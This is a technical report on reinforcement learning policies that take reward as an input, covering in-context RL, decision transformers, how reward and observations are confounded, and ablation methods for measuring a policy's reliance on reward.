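# Reward as an input to reinforcement learning policies: separating its influence from that of the observation

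## How reward becomes an input to a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, and a number called the reward measures how well it did. In most such systems, a learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the program during training, and the finished program runs without it. Some designs also give the program the reward as an input while it acts, alongside information about its surroundings, usually so that it can adapt to a task it has not met before. This makes it harder to explain what the program has learned. The same events tend to change both the reward and the other inputs, so its behaviour alone often doesn't show which of them its choices depend on.

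### Policies, observations and memory

A *policy* is the trained network that maps inputs to a choice of action. Strictly, its output is a probability for each available action, and the system draws one of them or takes the likeliest. The *observation* is everything the policy receives about the environment apart from the reward: the pixels of a game screen, say, or the joint angles of a robot. At each step t the policy receives an observation oₜ and produces an action aₜ, after which the environment produces a reward rₜ and the next observation. A run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* from step t is the sum of the rewards from there to the last step n,

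Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ,

and training usually aims to make it as large as possible on average. (Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which makes no difference here.) Papers often write s, for state, instead of o when the observation contains everything relevant about the environment.

A two-armed bandit is a machine with two levers. Each lever gives a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, and the probabilities are fixed within an episode but change between episodes. There is no observation. To do well, a policy has to try both levers and then favour the one that has rewarded it more often, so it needs some record of its earlier pulls and their rewards.

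Networks keep that trace in two main ways. A *recurrent* network carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state h, from one step to the next, and recomputes it each time from its old value and the new inputs. A *transformer* keeps the past inputs themselves, as a list of vectors called tokens, up to the length of its context window, and combines them by *attention*. From each token i it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the output at position i is a weighted average of the values,

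zᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where the coefficients cᵢⱼ are large when the product qᵢ · kⱼ is large, and sum to one. In the transformers that concern us, j runs only over positions up to i, so nothing from the future leaks in. If the query at the present step happens to match the keys of steps where a lever paid, the values from those steps dominate the average, and the next action can depend on them.

### The two roles of reward

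The number that the learning algorithm uses to update the weights is the *training reward*. REINFORCE, a simple member of the family of policy-gradient algorithms, shows where it enters. The policy plays through some episodes with its weights fixed, and the algorithm then changes the weights in proportion to

Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ).

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that makes this action more likely. A larger return Rₜ means a larger step in that direction. But the policy takes only the observation oₜ as input, not Rₜ.

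*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) starts from this fact. People often explain reinforcement learning with a dog that learns to sit because it gets a biscuit. According to the essay, the dog never gets the biscuit, and a closer comparison is with a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the rest. Reward likewise selects among possible networks, and the resulting network has never received any. Turner (2022) had made a similar argument some months earlier in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and later added a note that he was addressing model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

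Turner also pointed out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever reliably accompanies it. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the training reward did not favor either one.

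All this holds for policies that don't receive reward as an input, but designers can add it. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave their network the reward from its previous action at every step. The training algorithm also used that reward to adjust the network's weights. This report uses *reward input* to mean a reward value given to the policy while it acts.

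It is tempting to conclude that such a policy "gets" reward after all, in the sense of the dog and its biscuit. I don't think that follows, or at least

 not from the wiring alone. A reward input arrives at the front of the network like any pixel, and training builds a dependence on it only so far as the dependence leads to better-scoring actions. A policy can respond to the number without in any sense pursuing it.

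### Why designers add it

The reason is easiest to see when the task changes between episodes, as on the two-lever machine, where the payouts are the only evidence about which lever is better in the current episode. Wang and colleagues drew the two probabilities at random for each episode of 100 pulls, trained a recurrent network on 20,000 such episodes, and then froze the weights. On new machines the network still improved during an episode, and it lost less reward than two hand-designed strategies, Thompson sampling and UCB. Without the reward input, it performed at chance. *In-context reinforcement learning* is this kind of improvement, in which the policy uses past actions and rewards held in memory while its weights stay fixed.

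In some tasks, the observation leaves out information the agent needs. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang et al., 2022) uses a test environment called Dark Room, where the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid and observes only its own coordinates. The goal is an unmarked square that differs between tasks. Only the reward of 1 for reaching the goal indicates where it is, so a policy that keeps the reward in memory can go directly to the goal in the next episode, while a policy with only coordinates has to search again.

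### Three forms of reward input

The oldest of the three designs here gives a recurrent network the reward from the step before:

π(aₜ | oₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁).

The policy also needs its previous action as an input, since a payout is of little use without a record of which lever produced it. Two papers published this design in the same month, one by Wang and colleagues and the other, *RL²*, by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016). *RL²* also included a flag for the end of an episode. It kept the hidden state across several episodes of one task and reset it only when the task changed, so the network could use what it learned in the first episode during the second. On machines with five levers and 100 pulls, its policy earned 78.7 on average, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index, a strategy with an optimality guarantee in a closely related setting, and 49.9 for random pulling. With 50 levers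 and 500 pulls, the policy earned 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7.

A second form looks forward. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer on recorded episodes laid out as

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where R̂ₜ is the *return-to-go*, the total reward from step t to the end. In a recording this total is known, because the episode is over. The network learns to predict each recorded action from the tokens before it, and the weights change only to reduce the prediction error. So reward has no part in the update rule, which is the reverse of REINFORCE: it enters as an input and nowhere else in this stage of training.

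When the policy acts, future rewards are not yet known, so the user supplies a target return instead of their sum. If the target is 10 and the first action earns a reward of 1, the next return-to-go is 9. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with random walks on a graph, where the reward is −1 for every step spent away from the goal node. A model trained only on those walks produced shortest paths when given the highest possible return as its target. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses the same layout and describes the ideal decision transformer as a family of policies, one for each target.

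A return-to-go specifies the future return the policy should aim for, whereas rₜ₋₁ records a reward it has already received. However, the difference between two successive targets, R̂ₜ₋₁ − R̂ₜ, is the reward just earned, so a transformer with both tokens in its window has enough information to recover it.

The third form puts whole transitions in a transformer's context. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, gave their network a list of tuples (s, a, s′, r), each containing a state, action, next state and reward. The network then received a query state and had to predict the best action from it. In a new 5 × 5 grid with a hidden reward location, it came close to the maximum return after a single rewarded step in the context.

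Designers encode these tuples as tokens in different ways, which matters in practice for removing the reward later. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) uses separate tokens for the observation, action and reward of each transition. The bandit experiments in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) combine action and reward into one token and have no separate observation.

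A language model can receive rewards as numbers in its prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which the model produces a response, the surrounding software appends a numerical reward, and the growing record goes into the next prompt. However, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* that flipping or removing such rewards barely changed the rate of improvement.

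*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) shows the scale at which researchers now build such policies. It trains a transformer with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks, ranging from robot control to heating buildings. The transformer's context consists of (observation, action, reward) triples in random order. Polubarov and colleagues write that earlier general-purpose agents typically did not use reward at run time. They made tasks with the same input format share an encoder so that the network would have to rely on its context. This is a sensible way to do that, but the context also contains observations and actions, so the network may not be relying on the rewards in particular.

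The other system is LDM-v0, which Kulak (2026), in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, trained on about 3,000 environments. Its policy has the form

aₜ = LDM(o₁, …, oₜ; (a₁, r₁, d₁), …, (aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, dₜ₋₁)),

with d marking the end of an episode. It learned by imitating the actions of specialist policies, and matched their returns on roughly 1,000 environments. Those were environments from its own training set, where the observations may often be enough to identify the task, and Kulak's main experiments varied the size of the model and not its inputs. The scores are therefore compatible with a network that makes heavy use of past reward and with one that ignores it.

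### What an interpretability study asks

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. For a policy with a reward input, that means finding out whether its actions depend on the reward and, if they do, through what internal steps a reward changes a later action. Fang and Rajan asked the broader question of which learning algorithm had formed inside their transformer. They concluded that it matched neither of the standard textbook kinds, and that the network stored partial results in its context tokens and used them when choosing an action.

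A reward input in a network's diagram is weak evidence that reward influences the policy. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose recurrent network received the vector [oₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁], with the reward as a single real number. In each episode, the agent spent four steps gathering evidence about how a set of variables influenced one another, and a fifth answering a question about them. The evidence-gathering steps carried no reward except a penalty for illegal moves, and the reward for the answer came after the episode had ended. An agent that had learned to avoid illegal moves would therefore have received zero on the reward input at every step, and everything it needed to know came through the observation.

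Finding out what a network does with its reward input requires intervening on the network. An *ablation* removes an input or an internal component, or replaces it with something uninformative, to see how the behaviour changes. A *counterfactual input* sets one input to a specific value that did not occur and leaves the rest alone. On the two-lever machine, an experimenter could ablate the reward input by blanking out every payout. To test a counterfactual input, the experimenter could set the reward to 1 after a pull that paid nothing and watch whether the policy goes back to that lever.

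## Why the reward and the observation are hard to tell apart

### The lamp example

Two changes make the two-lever machine a cleaner test case. First, in each episode one lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull and the other always gives 0, and the rewarded lever varies between episodes. Second, the machine has a lamp. After each pull, the policy receives the reward r and an observation o, which is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 otherwise. Throughout training, the lamp lights exactly when the last pull gave a reward of 1.

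A policy does well here if it repeats a lever that paid and switches after one that didn't. At least four networks would do this:

- one that repeats the lever if r = 1;
- one that repeats it if o = 1;
- one that repeats it if either is 1;
- one that repeats it only if both are 1.

The only pairs (o, r) that occur in training are (1, 1) and (0, 0). All four networks repeat their last pull on (1, 1) and switch on (0, 0). If they start with the same pull, they receive the same lamp and reward, and they make the same pulls for the rest of the episode. Their returns are therefore identical, and further episodes would only add more copies of the same two pairs. To tell the networks apart, an experimenter has to give them a pair that never occurred in training.

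A real network may also land somewhere between these rules. Suppose it repeats the lever whenever

w_r · r + w_o · o + b

is positive, where w_r, w_o and b are learned numbers. Because r = o in all the training data, the expression equals (w_r + w_o) · r + b, and training constrains only the sum of the two weights. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The inputs are equal, so both weights receive the same change at every step, and the gap between them stays wherever the random starting values put it. Two training runs on the same data could then produce one network that leans on the lamp and another that leans on the reward. (In a bigger network the lamp might be a few pixels in an image while the reward is a clean number, which probably tilts things toward the reward.)

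*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many predictors with equally strong scores on held-out data from the training domain. These predictors can behave very differently once deployed. Held-out data don't help with the lamp because they come from the same machine, with the same working bulb.

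*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the same difficulty with two parts of the observation, without a reward input. Two agents had to reach a pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, matched the side the pill was on, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In the matched mazes, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. When the experimenters moved the pill independently of the floor, agent B still went left for a left-hand pill with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability 0.536, close to chance, because it had been following the floor. Watching the agents in matched mazes would not have revealed this difference.

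### Where the overlap comes from

The lamp is artificial, but ordinary environments produce the same overlap in several ways. In the simplest case, the environment computes the reward from things the policy can observe. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. A network that receives the whole grid can compute this reward from it, so the reward input repeats information in the observation as long as the rule stays the same between episodes.

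Partial observability reduces the overlap between the reward and the observation but doesn't necessarily remove it. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, describe a corridor of five cells where an agent earns one reward for picking up a load at one end and another for dropping it at the other. The observation shows whether the agent is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load, so the same observation can come with or without a reward. A policy with memory could mostly infer whether the agent has a load, because after the first visit to either end, this depends only on which end the agent visited last. The reward therefore adds information to the current observation but almost none to the history of observations and actions.

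Memory can also duplicate the information in the latest reward. In the lamp example, the first payout shows which lever is good for the rest of the episode. A recurrent network can store that in its hidden state, so by the tenth pull the latest reward only confirms it. An experimenter who changed the tenth reward and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the network ignores reward, when its choice still depends on the first one. The same can happen with a transformer that has earlier rewards in its context window.

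Earlier rewards also leave traces outside the network, in what the policy observes. A policy that finds the goal in Dark Room, the grid with the unmarked goal square, will head back there in the next episode, and from then on its coordinates depend on a reward it received earlier. Déletang and colleagues showed how heavily a policy can rely on such traces, using a visible cue instead of a reward. The floor at the start of a corridor indicated which way to turn at the far end. An agent with recurrent memory and an agent without memory both turned the right way at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory walked along one wall or the other according to the cue, then turned according to the wall it was next to. When the experimenters pushed it across to the opposite wall, its success rate fell to 11% for one cue and under 1% for the other, while the agent with memory stayed at 99.6%.

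#### Copying and timing

A policy may also follow neither the reward nor the observation. In a 100-pull episode on the lamp machine, a good policy guesses on the first pull and chooses the second based on whether the first was rewarded. By then it has found the good lever, so repeating the previous action is correct for the remaining 98 pulls. If a second network is trained to imitate recordings of this policy and learns only to copy the previous action, it will be wrong only on the second pull, in the half of episodes where the first guess failed. That is about 99.5% accuracy on the 99 pulls after the first. When this network chooses its own actions, it stays on its first lever for the whole episode and receives a total reward of 50 on average, while the policy it imitates receives 99.5.

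Imitation learning researchers, who train networks to reproduce an expert's actions, call this the *copycat problem*. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies the previous action as the misleading input, and treats the problem as a common special case of the causal confusion described in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The 2019 paper gives an example very close to the lamp, in which a network learns to drive from a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's recorded actions well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking.

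An earlier driving study compared networks with and without a record of the car's past positions. The network with the record predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989; lower is better), but on the road it covered only about half the distance, 145 against 269. It also had more collisions, 6.5 against 3.4 on average, though the spread was wide. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still describes this problem as a significant challenge. One remedy it cites is to hide the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

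Policies that receive the last reward as an input almost always receive the last action too, so copying that action is nearly always a possible explanation for what they do.

Timing can also make the reward's influence hard to identify. Suppose the machine swapped its good lever after the fiftieth pull of every training episode. A network could learn to change levers at that point because a pull failed to pay or because it had counted the pulls. A network that relied on the failed pull would lose one payout before changing levers, so if it changed exactly on time, the reward could not have been the cause.

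### The causal graph

A causal graph makes these routes easier to distinguish. It has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each quantity to the ones it directly affects. Let θ be the task, which on the lamp machine means which lever is good. The task and the last action aₜ₋₁ together determine both the reward rₜ₋₁ and the lamp oₜ. The reward, the lamp, the last action and the old memory all have arrows into the new memory hₜ, which has an arrow into the next action aₜ. That action then affects the next reward and observation, and the pattern repeats.

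Four routes in this graph can make the reward and the policy's choices go together:

- from the reward straight into the next action;
- from the reward into memory, and from there into an action many steps later;
- from the reward into an action, from that action into the environment, and back to the policy as a changed observation;
- from the task and the last action into both the reward and the lamp, and from the lamp into the next action.

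On the last of these routes, the reward does not influence the action. The two correlate only because they have common causes, which statisticians call *confounding*. De Haan and colleagues describe the same structure for driving, with the previous state and action as the confounder. A plain correlation between rewards and subsequent actions combines all four routes.

An *intervention* sets the reward input to a chosen value, cutting the arrows that normally lead into it. The reward then no longer varies with the lamp, so any remaining effect on the action must come from the reward. Déletang and colleagues illustrate the need for intervention with two agents in a corridor that step left or right together, where one leads and the other copies it. Without intervention, the probability that the blue agent was the leader stayed at 0.5 however the two moved. After the experimenters forced the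 red agent to the left and the blue agent still went right, the probability rose to 0.823.

An arrow in such a graph means only that one quantity *can* depend on another, as Everitt and colleagues point out, but a missing arrow rules the dependence out.

### Carries, needs, uses

"Does the reward matter to this policy?" could mean at least three things, and the answers can differ.

The reward input *carries* information if it reveals something about the task that the observations and actions leave open. The standard measure is the conditional mutual information

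I(r; θ | o, a) = H(θ | o, a) − H(θ | o, a, r),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the task in bits. After one pull with a working lamp, the lamp and the action already identify the good lever. Both terms are zero, so the reward carries nothing. Without the lamp, one bit of uncertainty remains until the reward removes it, so the reward carries 1 bit. If the lamp gives the wrong signal on 10% of pulls, the reward carries 0.47 bits.

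Good performance *needs* the reward input if the best policy with it earns more than the best policy without it. A reward can carry information that good performance doesn't need. Suppose the lamp works and the good lever pays 1 on some machines and 2 on others. The reward then identifies the type of machine, but the right lever is the same for both types. An ideal policy can't need a reward that carries no information, though a network of limited size or training might still do better with one.

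A particular network *uses* the reward input if its choice changes when the reward changes and everything else stays fixed:

π(a | o, h, r = 1) ≠ π(a | o, h, r = 0).

This has to hold for at least one combination of the other inputs, but not necessarily all. For example, the network that repeats a lever when either signal is 1 responds to the reward only while the lamp is off.

| Machine | Network | Carries | Needs | Uses |
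|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working lamp | follows the reward | no | no | yes |
| Working lamp | follows the lamp | no | no | no |
| Working lamp, good lever pays 1 or 2 | follows the lamp | yes | no | no |
| No lamp | follows the reward | yes | yes | yes |
| No lamp | copies its last action | yes | yes | no |

Whether the reward carries information depends on the data as well as on the environment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, study systems with an *encoder*, a network that compresses recorded transitions into a summary Z of the current task, which the policy then takes as an input. In one of their tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must run in a particular direction. The recordings for each direction come from a policy trained to run that way, so the robot's movements are enough to identify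 the task and the reward adds almost no information. They cite an earlier finding that an encoder trained on such data may ignore the rewards and use only the states and actions. It then fails when the recordings come from a policy trained for some other direction, because the reward is then needed to tell the tasks apart.

Li and colleagues analyse this by splitting the information in Z into a part from the state and action and a part from what the environment returned:

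I(Z; s, a, s′, r) = I(Z; s′, r | s, a) + I(Z; s, a).

This was the right split for their purpose, but it puts the next state and the reward in the same term. To separate the reward from the observation one has to apply the same rule again:

I(Z; s′, r | s, a) = I(Z; s′ | s, a) + I(Z; r | s, a, s′).

Only the last term concerns what the reward adds. That term describes what the summary contains, but a policy might not act on all of it.

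### The belief-state argument

There is a general argument that a policy has no use for past rewards. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument for the decision transformer in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*. The differences between successive returns-to-go are the past rewards, so the whole sequence of returns-to-go is equivalent to the latest one plus a list of those rewards. The question is whether the policy gains anything from the list that it doesn't get from the latest return-to-go.

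Their answer uses the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In a POMDP the environment has a hidden state s, and the policy receives only observations that depend on it. A policy can keep a *belief state* b, a probability for each possible hidden state, and update it after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Here T is the probability of moving from s to s′, and O is the probability of the observation in the new state. The belief state is a *sufficient statistic*, which means a policy that has it can act optimally without the rest of the history. The formula contains no reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that past rewards can't improve a decision, and that the policy should receive only the latest return-to-go, along with the observations and actions.

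The formula's weak point is its missing reward term. Wang, Liu and colleagues correctly attribute the omission to "the standard assumption in a POMDP", but that assumption is about what the policy receives. Baisero and Amato explain that rewards in a POMDP need not be observable. The reward serves to rank behaviours and may be available only during training, but an agent that did observe it could use it to infer the hidden state. A formula that leaves out the reward because the policy never receives it can't show that the reward would be useless to a policy that does receive it.

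This isn't a new point. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argued that rewards can help to identify the hidden state, and proposed an update that includes them. On several standard problems it had advantages in both speed and the quality of the solution. With the reward included, and assuming it depends on the old state and the action, the update becomes

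b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) P(r | s, a) b(s).

The new factor P(r | s, a) makes no difference if the observations and actions already determine the reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues assume this later in the paper, where they write that the policy in a POMDP can deduce the rewards from the observations and actions. That is true of the machine with the working lamp but not of the machine without a lamp, which is still an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is which lever is good. On that machine, their formula would never move the belief from one half for each lever, and the policy would earn 50 in 100 pulls on average. With the reward in the update, the belief becomes certain after one pull and the policy earns 99.5 on average.

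#### When the reward function is unknown

The argument fails in the same way for most of the tasks that lead designers to add a reward input. In these tasks the reward function itself changes between episodes, and past rewards are evidence about which one is in force. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, define the belief for this case as a probability over possible reward and transition functions given everything so far, past rewards included. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the update for a task θ as

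b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P_θ(s′ | s, a) · R_θ(r | s, a),

where the last factor is the probability of the reward under that task. Suppose the good lever pays on 80% of pulls and the bad one on 20%, with no lamp. The belief that the left lever is good starts at 0.5. One payout from it raises this to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. Without the reward factor it would never move.

A reward of zero can be evidence too. In one of Zintgraf and colleagues' tasks, the agent searches a grid for a hidden goal, and each visit to a square without a reward rules that square out and makes the remaining ones more likely. The observation is just the agent's position, so it would be the same wherever the goal was. The best strategy is to search the candidate squares systematically until the agent finds the goal, and a policy could not carry this strategy through to the next episode without keeping track of the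 zeros and the position of the reward.

*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) treats the unknown task as part of the hidden state, which makes the whole problem an ordinary POMDP. The environment's state is fully visible, and the reward depends on both the state and the task. Even in this POMDP, if the tasks differ only in their rewards, the observations contain no evidence about the task, so a belief update without rewards gives no information about it. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams also include past rewards as inputs to the action when the reward function is unknown, along with past states and actions. If the policy's designers know the function, the action needs an arrow only from the current state.

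Wang, Liu and colleagues concede much of this near the end of their paper. They accept that past rewards help where the belief update depends on them, and describe such problems as outside the standard POMDP assumption. They also allow that rewards may help a network learn even where they are redundant in theory, for instance when two states look nearly the same but give very different rewards. In both cases they would rather include the reward in the observation than give it a separate token. That may be efficient, but it would make the reward's influence harder to separate from the observation's.

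#### What their experiments support

The experiments fit the narrower claim. On recorded data from three simulated robots, Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the original decision transformer with a version that blocks attention to all but the latest return-to-go. Across nine datasets, the blocked version's normalised score differed from the original's by −0.7 to +1.5 points. Past rewards therefore added little to performance, as expected, because the current state should be all a policy needs in these tasks.

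The full redesign gained much more, up to 31 points on one dataset. It also used the latest return-to-go to rescale the network's output just before the choice of action. Since blocking the old values achieved so little by itself, most of the gain probably comes from the rescaling and not from removing redundant rewards.

Both versions also keep reward in the policy's inputs. While the policy acts, the latest return-to-go equals the original target minus everything earned so far, so the network still receives a running total of past rewards through that number. The redundancy argument, where it holds, is about the information in the reward and what an ideal policy needs. A trained decision transformer may still use its past rewards, just as a network on the lamp machine may follow the payout and ignore a lamp that would work equally well.

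## Removing the reward from a trained policy

The most direct way to find out whether a network uses its reward input is to remove the reward and see whether the network's actions change. In a *frozen ablation*, an experimenter replaces the reward input of a trained policy with an uninformative value and leaves the weights unchanged. This requires no training and tests the same network whose behaviour needs explaining, but hardly any value is uninformative to every network.

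### The procedure

The experimenter replaces the reward with a chosen value from the first step of the episode. Starting later would leave real rewards in memory, and on the lamp machine a network needs only the first payout. With a transformer, the replacement has to cover every reward in the context window. A decision transformer is harder to handle because successive returns-to-go differ by the reward just earned. Holding the return-to-go at its starting value hides past rewards, but the network then receives the same values it would receive if it had earned nothing.

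The policy then runs once with the real rewards and once with the replacements. The most sensitive comparison is between the action probabilities at each step, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / π̃(a)],

where π(a) is the probability of action a with the real reward and π̃(a) its probability with the replacement. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If a policy repeats its lever with probability 0.9 on the real reward and 0.5 on the replacement, D is 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits). A positive D need not mean different behaviour. If the system always takes the likeliest action, a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 changes nothing that it does.

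Where each step has a correct or recorded action, the experimenter can also compare the loss, usually the average of −log π̃ for that action. Better predictions on some steps can cancel worse ones on others in this average, so Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, also compares the changes in probability action by action. The third measure is the return, which shows whether the changed actions affect performance.

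An easy check is to compare the first action of the episode in the runs with and without reward. It should be the same in both, because no reward has arrived yet. When Xie deleted rewards from the histories given to a language model, the log-probability of the first choice shifted by up to 0.095, although nothing before that choice had changed. Xie discarded those results and repeated the evaluation with every input padded to its original length, and the difference was then exactly zero.

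### Replay and rollout

In *replay*, the policy receives a recorded history with the rewards replaced. It produces action probabilities at every step, but these don't change the rest of the recording, so replay isolates the direct effect of the reward input, including any effect through memory. In a *rollout*, the policy acts, so the measured effect also includes the different observations and rewards from the environment that result from changed actions.

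The two can give very different results. Suppose a network on the lamp machine uses the reward only once, to choose its second lever based on the first payout, and then copies its last action for the remaining 98 pulls. With real rewards it earns 99.5 on average. If we set every reward input to 0 and replay its recorded episodes, the second choice changes in the half of episodes where the first pull paid. Later choices stay the same because the recording keeps supplying the good lever as the last action, so the ablation alters about 0.5% of the choices.

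In a rollout with the same replacement, this network always switches levers after the first pull. If it pulled the good lever first, it moves to the bad one, stays there, and collects a total of 1. If it pulled the bad lever first, it moves to the good one and collects 99. The average falls to 50, the same as for random pulling.

The opposite happens when an input only decides between equally good options. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes an agent crossing a city that turns left at a junction if it observes a road sign and right otherwise, where both routes are equally short. Removing the sign changes the agent's action but does not reduce its performance. Beechey and colleagues therefore accept that the sign is important to the agent's decision, but not that it is important to the agent's performance.

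To learn what an input contributes to the return, the experimenter has to let the policy act without it. Many policies come with a value function, a second output that predicts the return, but hiding an input and measuring the change in this prediction is not enough. The value function predicts the return for a policy that goes on acting with all its inputs. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, for example, an optimal player always draws, so its predicted return is zero whichever squares the experimenter hides. If the player had to act without seeing those squares, it could miss a block and lose.

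### What to put in the reward's place

Zero is the obvious candidate, but it is often a real reward with a definite meaning. On the lamp machine, a 0 means that the last lever didn't pay, so a reward-following network will switch levers after every pull. In a task that charges −1 for each step away from the goal, a 0 means that the agent has arrived. Setting the reward to zero in these tasks supplies false information instead of removing information. (The same edit in language model prompts has given conflicting results: *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports worse performance without rewards, while Kwon and colleagues found almost no change.)

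Replacing the reward with its mean avoids an input with a definite meaning, but the mean may be a value that never occurred in training. If the machine pays 0 or 1 equally often, the mean is 0.5, and the response of a reward-following network depends on its threshold. A network with a threshold of 0.3 would treat every pull as a success, and one with a threshold of 0.7 would treat every pull as a failure. Training on zeros and ones does not favor either threshold.

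Another option is to replace the rewards with those from a different episode, which keeps the values and their order realistic but breaks their connection to the actions. Shuffling the rewards within an episode preserves their total but destroys their timing. Both edits can fail to remove anything if the rewards barely vary. Once a good policy has found the rewarded lever, every later reward is 1, so a shuffle moves at most a single 0, and another episode's rewards can differ only on the first pull. Both edits work better when rewards vary throughout the episode.

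Xie measured how much the choice matters. The study is mainly about networks that predict the choices of a simulated learner, but the learner itself is a policy with a reward input, and Xie wrote its rule, so its dependence on reward is no mystery. It chooses among four levers whose average payouts, on a scale from 0 to 100, drift over 200 trials. It keeps an estimate Q for each lever, starting at 50, and after each pull moves the chosen lever's estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward r:

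Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

The reward-only version of the learner gives a probability of 0.925 to the lever with the highest estimate and 0.025 to each of the others. Xie replayed recorded choices through this learner, replacing all past rewards with either those of another simulated participant or a constant 50. The other participant's rewards raised the loss by 2.060 nats per choice, and the constant raised it by 1.043.

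Two reasonable edits gave answers that differed by a factor of two for the same policy on the same recordings, because the rule responds differently to each. A constant 50 never moves an estimate away from 50, so the four levers tie, each gets a probability of 0.25, and the loss is log 4, or 1.39. When another participant's rewards make the learner favour the wrong lever, the recorded choice has a probability of only 0.025 and a loss of 3.69. Neither answer is the definitive size of the reward's influence, and a comparison between policies is fair only if both receive the same replacement.

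Deleting the reward tokens altogether was the least trustworthy edit in Xie's experiments. For a transformer trained to predict the learner's choices, deletion raised the loss by 0.257 nats in a condition where those choices didn't depend on reward at all. Most of this increase is probably damage from the unfamiliar format, because deletion moves every later token to a new position and the network had never received such sequences. In the condition where reward alone drove the choices, deletion raised the transformer's loss by 0.220 nats and borrowed rewards raised it by 0.094. The order was reversed for a recurrent network, where deletion raised the loss by 0.470 nats and borrowed rewards raised it by 0.502.

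These predictors also responded much less to the borrowed rewards than the learner did. The learner's loss rose by 2.060, while a fine-tuned language model's rose by only 0.206, even though the model predicted the learner's choices well. This is probably because much about past rewards can already be inferred from past choices. In a second task, the learner searched a grid of 25 squares with related payouts. The learner's loss rose by 1.504 in this task, the language model's by 0.715, and the transformer's by only 0.015.

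A policy trained by imitation, as with algorithm distillation and the large decision models, may depend only weakly on reward even when the agent it imitates depends entirely on reward. Measuring the policy's dependence on reward therefore requires testing the policy itself.

Experimenters must also choose how much of the reward history to replace. Xie treats replacing every past reward, only the latest, and those after trial 150 as different operations, and warns that a small effect from changing one reward doesn't imply a small effect from changing them all.

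### Pairs that never occurred in training

None of these replacements depends on the observation. For example, setting the reward to 0 after a rewarded pull with the lamp lit creates the pair (o, r) = (1, 0), which never occurred in training. Researchers who study feature importance (how much each input contributes to a model's output) disagree about whether results from such inputs are meaningful.

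Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that a popular method for measuring how much a model relies on an input is misleading. The method shuffles that input across examples and measures how much the error rises. They point out that if a model takes both gender and pregnancy as inputs, this method evaluates it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. They also ran simulations in which ten inputs contributed to an outcome with known weights, and two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to rely more on the correlated pair than on three other inputs with the same weight. For linear models, the method ranked the inputs correctly.

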